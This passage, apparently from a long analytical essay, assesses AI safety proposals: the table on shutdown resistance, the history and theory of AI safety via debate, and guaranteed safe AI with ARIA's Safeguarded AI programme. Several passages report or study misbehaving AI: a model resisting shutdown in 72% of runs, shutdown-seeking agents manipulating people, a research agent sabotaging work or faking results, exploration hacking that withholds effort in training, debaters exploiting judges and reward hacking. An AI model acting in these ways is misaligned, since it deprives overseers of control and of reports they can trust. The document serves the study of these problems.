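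In 2020, Gabriel wrote that moral theories based on weighing reasons demanded abilities well beyond most AI systems of the time. That obstacle is smaller now that language models discuss reasons fluently, though a model may not act on the reasons it discusses.

Developers who have an AI infer values from human behaviour would still have to make value judgements of their own, such as whose behaviour it should learn from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Gabriel adds that people's existing choices can be mistaken, so data about those choices cannot settle what an AI ought to do. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of the research literature, that separating the technical side from the normative side is a convenient way to narrow a paper but obscures how the two interact. The review found comparatively little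 work on the normative side, and that work mostly stayed at a high conceptual level instead of leading to processes that someone could carry out.

These are good reasons to reassess a goal as the work proceeds, but the revised goal still has to be judged on its merits. Wild cards will help many users of the text editor, but someone searching for a literal asterisk may now get the wrong results. The programmers still have to decide whether the new search command is better than the old one, however easy it was to write. The randomising agents also have to be judged on their merits, given Thorstad's objection to their safety tax.

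Gabriel concludes only that methods may influence which values developers can encode, and he suggests that developers design systems to be open to many values. If they succeeded, the simple thesis would be closer to true.

Evaluators can guard against unnoticed changes to a project's goal by keeping a dated record of each version and comparing the current one with the default outcome. Otherwise, the goal could drift towards whatever is easiest to build, and the project could still report that it has reached its target.

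### Checking the live paths

To find out whether a particular proposal's benefits depend on the method, an evaluator can list the implementation paths that someone has both the means and a reason to take. The evaluator can then judge the benefit of each path and see whether the judgments differ. The list should include cheap and partial versions, even ones that the proposers would disown.

The council can reject the town's flood wall without choosing a material, because a brick wall and a concrete wall would push the same water into the village opposite. It could not judge "flood protection" as a whole, because a wall would harm the village while a reservoir upstream might protect both places.

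"An AI agent that does not resist shutdown" is more like flood protection than like the wall:

| Path | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct an ordinary model to allow shutdown | Cheap, and keeps the model's usefulness | Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs |
| Train an agent to choose its run length at random | Weakens the motive to resist | Gives up what it could gain from longer runs |
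| Make shutdown the agent's goal | Removes the motive to resist | Gives it a reason to manipulate people into switching it off |

An evaluator might welcome one of these agents and reject another, so the phrase covers agents with different conditional benefits. One remedy is to narrow the target by also requiring, as Soares and colleagues did, that the agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. This rules out shutdown-seeking AI. The benefit becomes more uniform, but the target becomes less feasible because fewer paths qualify.

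An evaluator who defines success more narrowly still has to count the paths that the definition excludes. In the Scientist AI example, an evaluator could count only the full design as success, which gives a feasibility of 0.2, a benefit of 10 and a product of 2. But work on the proposal might still lead developers to one of the other two versions, which together contribute 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. That contribution now counts as a side effect, so V is still 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

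The test also shows how much an evaluator needs to know about the individual probabilities. If the benefit is between 8 and 10 on every live path and total feasibility is 0.6, then V is between 4.8 and 6, however the probability is divided. The evaluator can safely judge the benefit first and leave the choice of method for later. In the Scientist AI example, the benefits range from −15 to 10, so with the same total feasibility V could be anywhere from −9 to 6. If the probabilities of the other two paths stay the same, V becomes negative once the probability of the harmful path, in which developers train the predictor on its own results, exceeds about 17%.

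An evaluator can't assess implementation paths that no one has thought of yet, so a favourable verdict should name the paths it covers. For example, an evaluator could write "Scientist AI is beneficial if developers train the predictor only on fixed data" instead of "Scientist AI is beneficial", so that others know which version the verdict covers and can check whether developers build that version.

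## What did the case of AI safety via debate show?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the benefits of debate between AI systems long before anyone knew how to train AI systems to debate reliably. Researchers have been testing the idea and fixing its flaws ever since, so its history shows how well an early assessment of benefits can hold up.

People can reward an AI for good answers only if they can recognise them, and good answers are harder to recognise when the questions are harder. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service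 takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't think another statement would change the judge's mind.

One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers would use the verdicts to train both. The debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, people could use the model's first answer without holding a debate. The goal is an AI that answers honestly even when people can't check the answer unaided. Irving and colleagues hoped it would be about as capable as an AI trained without safety measures. All of this depends on their central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They wrote that only evidence could settle whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

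### What perfect debaters could do

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. A judge works in *polynomial time* if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single AI supplies a proof to check, the judge can answer those in NP, which is probably a larger class. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

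Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says that 15 are in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. Bob knows that the upper half has only 10, so he challenges that figure, and Alice has to split that half again. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number. If Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime, the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. A count up to a billion would take only about 30 splits.

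Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE. They argued that, in theory, debate would be limited by the models' ability rather than by people's ability to judge them.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and with four pixels, 48.2%. In the debate, two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole picture, committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the lying program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

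The rules helped the honest program, because neither program could lie about a pixel. The judge also had less information than the debaters, rather than less ability. Irving and colleagues chose this setup as a substitute for debaters that think better than the judge, since few such systems existed. Later experiments gave reason to doubt that a gap in information is like a gap in ability.

### A flaw that neither side can find

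Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions. Dishonest debaters at first used evasion and ambiguity, and new rules dealt with these tactics. One rule, *cross-examination*, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what has been said since. But Barnes and Christiano had no rule against *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

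They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any could proceed as follows:

1. She picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it.
2. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he would need to know roughly where the factors are, and if he could do that at every step he could find them.
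3. He challenges one claim at random, and she splits that range in the same way.
4. They reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. It is almost certainly true, so the dishonest debater wins.

If she split the whole range into 1,000 parts, at most two would contain a factor, so a random challenge would expose her at most 0.2% of the time.

The judge can't rule against every long argument that is hard to check, because an honest expert's argument may look the same, with the dishonest debater insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who can't name a faulty step. Barnes and Christiano thought that an honest debater could probably answer the obfuscated argument in the RSA case by explaining that a failure to find factors proves very little. They saw no similar answer in the physics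 debates, where it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

The assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power fails here. With that power, the honest debater would factor the number and challenge the right claim, just as Bob knew how many primes there are between 51 and 100. The problem would arise even with an unbiased judge. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are the conclusions with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such proof, and that iterated amplification faces the same limit.

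### Two repairs and their conditions

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by having one debater write out the whole argument. The opponent then names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that, in the basic version, an honest debater can always win with little more work than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

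The proof assumes that people could check the full argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about any step. Because human opinions vary, it also requires that small errors in estimating them can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might estimate, for example, that three-quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in one of them. If its opponent objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with the estimate. K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in such estimates, and the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K.

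A constant number of judgements can still be large. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show how many. Writing out the argument may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, while the version that people could check is too long for it to produce.

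*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting arguments into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error.

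Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she has a 75% chance of being right and gaining 0.25, and a 25% chance of being wrong and losing 0.75. Her average gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore zero.

An honest prover can still secure a reward if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion too often. The number ρ is the largest factor by which the argument can multiply those errors. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support it, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance of error in the conclusion. If a proof has 100 steps that must all be right,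 ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could ruin it. The protocol stays safe by rejecting unstable arguments, even when their conclusions are true.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. For arguments with a ρ of 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions only if the prover has known, stable arguments for all but a few questions in a million. In the same case, the bound on the estimator's extra computing power includes a factor of about 170 billion, and it grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. These are worst-case figures, and real debaters might need much less.

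An early version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it with a new definition of stability. Barnes raised a different objection in 2025, in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary for other researchers. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Her problem was how to tell an honest complicated argument from an obfuscated one, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments.

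| Version | What the honest side needs | Questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Everything in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Time to write out or check the full argument | Those with a full argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | A prover who knows every subclaim, or an estimator with more computing power than the prover | Those with a stable argument that the prover can find |

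### What the experiments measured

Most experiments have tested whether a debate helps the judge choose the right answer. The results are mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In studies up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, much as in the digit experiment. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped in this second case only if the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers.

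The gap in ability between the AI and its overseer also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap. But success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger, and debate is meant for systems much stronger than their judges.

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people and several AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

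| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one AI argue for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains for human judges and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. The people who saw a debate started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Afterwards they were only about nine percentage points ahead of those who had heard a single AI. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

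Barnes has argued that experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. By that standard, 57.6% falls far short. The weaker results for AI judges are also a concern, because human time is expensive and Irving and colleagues expected to use models trained to predict human verdicts as the judges in most debates. The AI judges in this experiment had no such training, though, so the results don't rule out that plan.

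These experiments also leave out the training that the 2018 proposal relies on to make honesty the best strategy. Carro and colleagues told each debater which side to take and did not train either to win. According to their summary, Wells and colleagues (2026) did train debaters, with a weaker AI as judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on feedback from an AI. That is closer to the benefit the proposal promised, but they compared debate with only one baseline.

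### What the safety case could not yet prove

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a safety case based on debate would need. All four authors were affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

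Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, in place of one to two weeks of human work. It then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Debate training continues throughout its use. The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What was still missing in 2025 |
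|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can | Evidence that ordinary training finds such play, and that the agent isn't holding back |
| An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof that obfuscated arguments fail, evidence of stability, and a limit on the judges' systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low during use | Evidence that continued training corrects the agent quickly enough |
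| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Analysis showing how many bad actions sabotage takes, and that separate runs can't coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues say that the lack of evidence on whether the agent would hold back during training is a major gap. The agent might never try certain strategies, so training couldn't reinforce them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and the sketch lists several ideas for detecting it but no reliable method. The sketch also leaves two evidence boxes blank, one for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could fail and the other for stability.

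The claim about rare errors has other problems. Some truths may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A debater may also successfully defend a falsehood by using a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The last claim depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate would give the agent about a 0.3% chance of reaching 20, and a 2% rate would give it more than a 50% chance. An agent that could concentrate its errors in one run would be more likely to reach 20 than either figure suggests. Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to uses where a few mistakes do little harm, and conclude that even there it was not strong with the techniques of the time.

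The corrected 2026 theorem supplies much of the missing proof about obfuscated arguments, but only for stable arguments. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find the strategies it describes, and it has no bearing on whether judges share a bias.

### Was it right to assess the benefits first?

The 2018 assessment correctly identified debate's purpose, which in the safety case is still to provide feedback on work that people can't judge unaided. Irving and colleagues also anticipated many of the later difficulties. They worried that judges would believe what they wanted to hear, that training might not settle on good play, and that debate might work badly for arguments that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. All three are gaps in the safety case written seven years later.

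Irving and colleagues' ideal model could not have revealed obfuscated arguments, because debaters with unlimited computing power can find every flaw. But someone could have found the problem on paper by limiting the debaters' computing power as well as the judge's. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know the correct count for each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cited for this takes exponential time, so a failure story could have started there. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The debates between people showed how often a dishonest debater could build such an argument in ordinary language, which was much harder to work out in advance.

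The benefits also turned out to depend on the method. The repairs cover fewer questions than the ideal result and change how much work it takes to use the system. Under the 2018 proposal, people would normally use the trained model's answer without a debate, whereas the 2023 protocol requires the models to debate every time, though without a human judge. An evaluator who kept the original estimate of the benefits after these changes would have overstated them.

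Researchers deciding what to explore would have been wrong to wait for a method. The work needed little more than their time, and both repairs started from the exact statement of what perfect debaters could do. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to pay for a large training programme should have been more cautious, because the PSPACE result showed that the target was coherent, but the size of the benefit was unknown until someone studied debaters with limited computing power.

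Much of that uncertainty remains, because nobody knows what share of important questions have stable arguments. Debate could still deliver much of what its proposers hoped for if most do, but it will be a specialised tool if few do. Pfau has suggested a way to start measuring that share. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. The judge wouldn't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Researchers could run this test now, without solving exploration hacking or building the full training system.

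## Why do verdicts on guaranteed safe AI differ?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches, and people who reach opposite verdicts on it have often assessed different ones. Critics and defenders of the debate approach have at least been discussing the same thing, because debate is a single game with stated rules.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass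 the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance, because testers can miss serious faults. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

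### What a guarantee would say

Suppose the town that floods builds a reservoir upstream and lets an AI set the gates. The world model's assumptions are that a storm brings at most 500 cubic metres of water a second and lasts at most 48 hours, that there is always enough time between storms to make room for the next one, and that the gates can release 400 cubic metres a second. The specification is that water never goes over the dam and that the gates never release more than 400 cubic metres a second, the most the river can carry without flooding the town or the village opposite.

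In the worst storm that the model allows, the reservoir gains 100 cubic metres of water a second, or 17.28 million cubic metres over 48 hours. The verifier therefore blocks any gate setting that would leave less free space than that when a storm arrives, and requires fully open gates during the worst storms. If the assumptions hold, this guarantees that the reservoir will never overflow and its releases will never cause a flood.

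A storm that brought 600 cubic metres of water a second could add 34.56 million cubic metres and send water over the dam without contradicting the proof. A jammed gate could do the same, because the model leaves that possibility out. The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. An AI that kept the reservoir empty all summer would satisfy the specification and leave the farms without water.

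Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the first of these gaps. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance that some assumption fails is one in 10,000 each day, or about once in 27 years. Over ten years, the formula gives a minimum probability of safety of 69%, even though the proof is perfect. If the daily chance is one in 100,000, the minimum is 96%. The town's real protection may be better, since not every broken assumption causes a flood, but calculating the minimum requires an estimate of ε, which has to come from river records and engineers' experience.

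### How strict each part can be

The paper ranks possible world models and specifications on two scales:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people can test against scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
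| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited |
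| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context |

The guarantee can also vary in strength. At best, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification for every input. Otherwise, it might prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or only estimate such a limit, with the estimate becoming reliable as computing power grows.

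Both scales rank components by how much safety they would provide *if someone built them successfully*, so a high level is not evidence that a component is feasible. A system can also combine components at different levels. The reservoir would need roughly a level 3 model, which hydrologists could audit, and a level 3 specification.

It is harder to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI itself *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, and finding one is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

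### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered faults in the code, not the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave the other 80%. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they won't crash, despite heavy investment and the lives at stake. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour, over short periods.

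Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's 17 authors, replies that engineers already model the physical world well enough to build bridges that last for centuries. They have equations, measured properties of materials, and a good idea of where both stop being valid. If someone wrote these rules in a formal language, a program could check that a design follows them, and the town wouldn't have to trust an expert. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack a specified class of adversary could make. Such proofs would answer the objection, but they require a model of the adversary as well as the bridge,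 which makes the world model harder to get right.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. His example is a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. To know whether a new virus is harmful, he argues, people would have to simulate its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure its starting state in enough detail.

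Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, replies that a guarantee needs only a *sound overapproximation*, not an exact prediction. Such a model may allow for things that never happen, but it never excludes anything that could. The reservoir's model is an example, because it gives a limit on the inflow without predicting it. For a virus, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she grants that her wider scheme for protecting against dangerous DNA is beyond present capabilities.

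Omohundro answers the same objection with a more modest proposal. The machine would make only sequences that a safety board had approved and signed, and the proof would cover only the lock that enforces this. That seems much more feasible, but it also guarantees less, since a sequence the board approved by mistake would pass. Each reply proposes a different machine instead of showing how to build the one Dickson attacked, and each machine has its own benefit and feasibility.

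### Has the difficulty only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that the three components shift the original problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and still wants verification to be part of a mixed portfolio.

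Ammann replies that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point, and also argue that if an AI is powerful enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI's model of the world can be accurate even if people can't audit it. They also suspect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability wherever the model has to include human behaviour. They propose allowing for every plausible human response without predicting any of them, but the more responses a model allows, the fewer actions a verifier can approve.

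Moving a difficulty can still be progress if it becomes easier to inspect. Nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters whether its flood policy is safe, but a hydrologist can compare "at most 500 cubic metres a second" with a century of records. For an assistant that talks to anyone about anything, the difficulty moves into a model of how people respond to words, where mistakes are hardly easier to find.

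Four smaller objections have fairly direct replies:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Hatfield-Dodds: even a small language model is far too large to verify | Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and would verify what comes out of the model instead |
| Hatfield-Dodds: anyone can turn a tool into an agent by running its advice in a loop | Omohundro: infrastructure should refuse any action that arrives without a proof that it obeys the rules |
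| Dickson: AI will help with proofs, but not with modelling until it is superintelligent | Ammann: AI assistants can already help people write models and find gaps in them, while people audit the result |
| Dickson: a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them | Ammann: cryptography and secure hardware could tie a proof to one system |

The reply on agents depends on most important infrastructure having such checks, and building them would be a huge project. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks banning general AI in favour of verified tools would be uncompetitive, because hand-written software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

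Ammann would add a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. If the river rose faster than the model allows, a simpler backup controller would take over. The verifier would then only have to show that the backup could still restore safety over the next few steps, which is easier than proving the main AI safe for ten years. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That isn't quite right, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests something stronger than one layer of protection among several.

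### Two versions of one proposal

After Ammann published her replies, Hatfield-Dodds made a different complaint. He wrote that advocates describe well-understood closed domains, without natural language, when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when explaining why it matters. He added that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

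The texts give him some support. The 2024 paper presents its strategies as a way to solve the AI safety problem "in general", including for AI more intelligent than people. Ammann, by contrast, says the approach isn't promising for chatbots and fits areas with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She still wants to use it to contain very capable AI that could exploit human psychology. When another critic asked how anyone would model psychology soundly enough for that, the best available answer was to restrict the output. If the verifier accepts only an answer with a proof that no other answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can't include a hidden or persuasive message. This could work for a gate setting but not for a letter of condolence, which has no uniquely correct wording.

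Critics can also switch between versions of a proposal. Dickson's simulated-body objection is a serious problem for a machine that evaluates unfamiliar DNA, but it doesn't apply to one that checks for a signature.

Assessors can avoid this by writing down which version of the proposal they mean before scoring it. A short paragraph is enough if it states what the system does, where people will use it, what the guarantee covers, what kinds of attack it has to survive, and what people would use otherwise. Every later estimate of benefit or feasibility then has to refer to that paragraph, and evidence about another version counts only if someone explains why it applies to this one.

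| | Narrow version: the reservoir controller | Broad version: a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Limits on inflow, storage and gates | How any user might act on any answer |
| Specification | No overflow, and no release above 400 cubic metres a second | No harm to anyone, including in disputed cases |
| Likely attacks | Tampering with gates or sensors | Any request that a user can think of |
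| Default outcome | Ordinary control software, some of it already verified | Assistants with ordinary safety training |
| Conditional benefit | Modest and local | Enormous |
| Feasibility | High, if the river's records are good | Very low with any method now in sight |

The formula for model error shows how much the two versions differ. If the assistant's world model had a 1% chance of being wrong about each answer, the guarantee for 300 answers would be only about 5%, which is useless to someone who might ask that many questions in a month.

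Invented scores show how switching between the controller and the assistant can change a verdict. If the controller scores 0.8 for feasibility and 2 for benefit, and the assistant scores 0.01 and 100, multiplying each system's scores gives 1.6 for the controller and 1 for the assistant. An advocate who combines the controller's feasibility with the assistant's benefit gets 80, which is 50 times the higher of those results. A critic who combines the assistant's feasibility with the controller's benefit gets 0.02. Both could defend each number they used, so their disagreement could last for years.

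Using realistic estimates, the controller is worth building if it costs less than the extra flood damage it would prevent compared with ordinary software. Some exploratory research on the assistant may be worthwhile because the potential benefit is so large, but nobody should plan to rely on it.

Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to something broad. Their benefits would add up, since a hundred safe reservoirs are worth more than one. But they would do little about the risk from a general assistant that people still use for everything else, unless the narrow systems also protected against it. That suggests a third version, verified software for the systems a hostile AI would attack. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be very welcome, but he sees it as a possible part of an AI safety agenda rather than an agenda in its own right.

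### What ARIA's programme has found so far

The main public test of the idea has ended up roughly at the third version. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs to the end of 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

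The plan had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported in April 2025 that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees in safety-critical sectors, and that Oxford researchers would lead two of the projects.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the skills he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools instead. The reason for the cancellation is mildly good news for feasibility,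 since it implies that writing proofs, one of the most laborious steps, is getting easier without ARIA's help.

ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, a change that is harder to read favourably than the last. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to give people access to AI than a general chat service. It had supposed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, but now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both reasons lower the conditional benefit of the original version, because gatekeepers, like the Scientist AI's check on agents, help only where developers adopt them. Neither reason shows that a guarantee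 for a physical system is technically infeasible.

The revised aim is to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software and models, and to demonstrate what it can do for security. There is a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. However, proofs took disproportionately more effort as systems grew. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents ARIA's new £20 million call as a test of whether AI can now remove that obstacle for industrial software, with projects that run in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.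 A further round, advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* with a cut-off of 31 October 2026, offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds verified components.

Software suits this approach because programs follow known rules, so the world model is easier to write than in other domains. Even there, the guarantee has limits. In its call, ARIA (2026) describes a proof as confining behaviour to the specification, so it doesn't remove flaws in the specification or stop attacks that don't go through the software. In her thesis, Ammann comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's view on this point. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. She also lists Dickson's question of how to tell that a proof belongs to a particular system as a challenge that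 still needs work.

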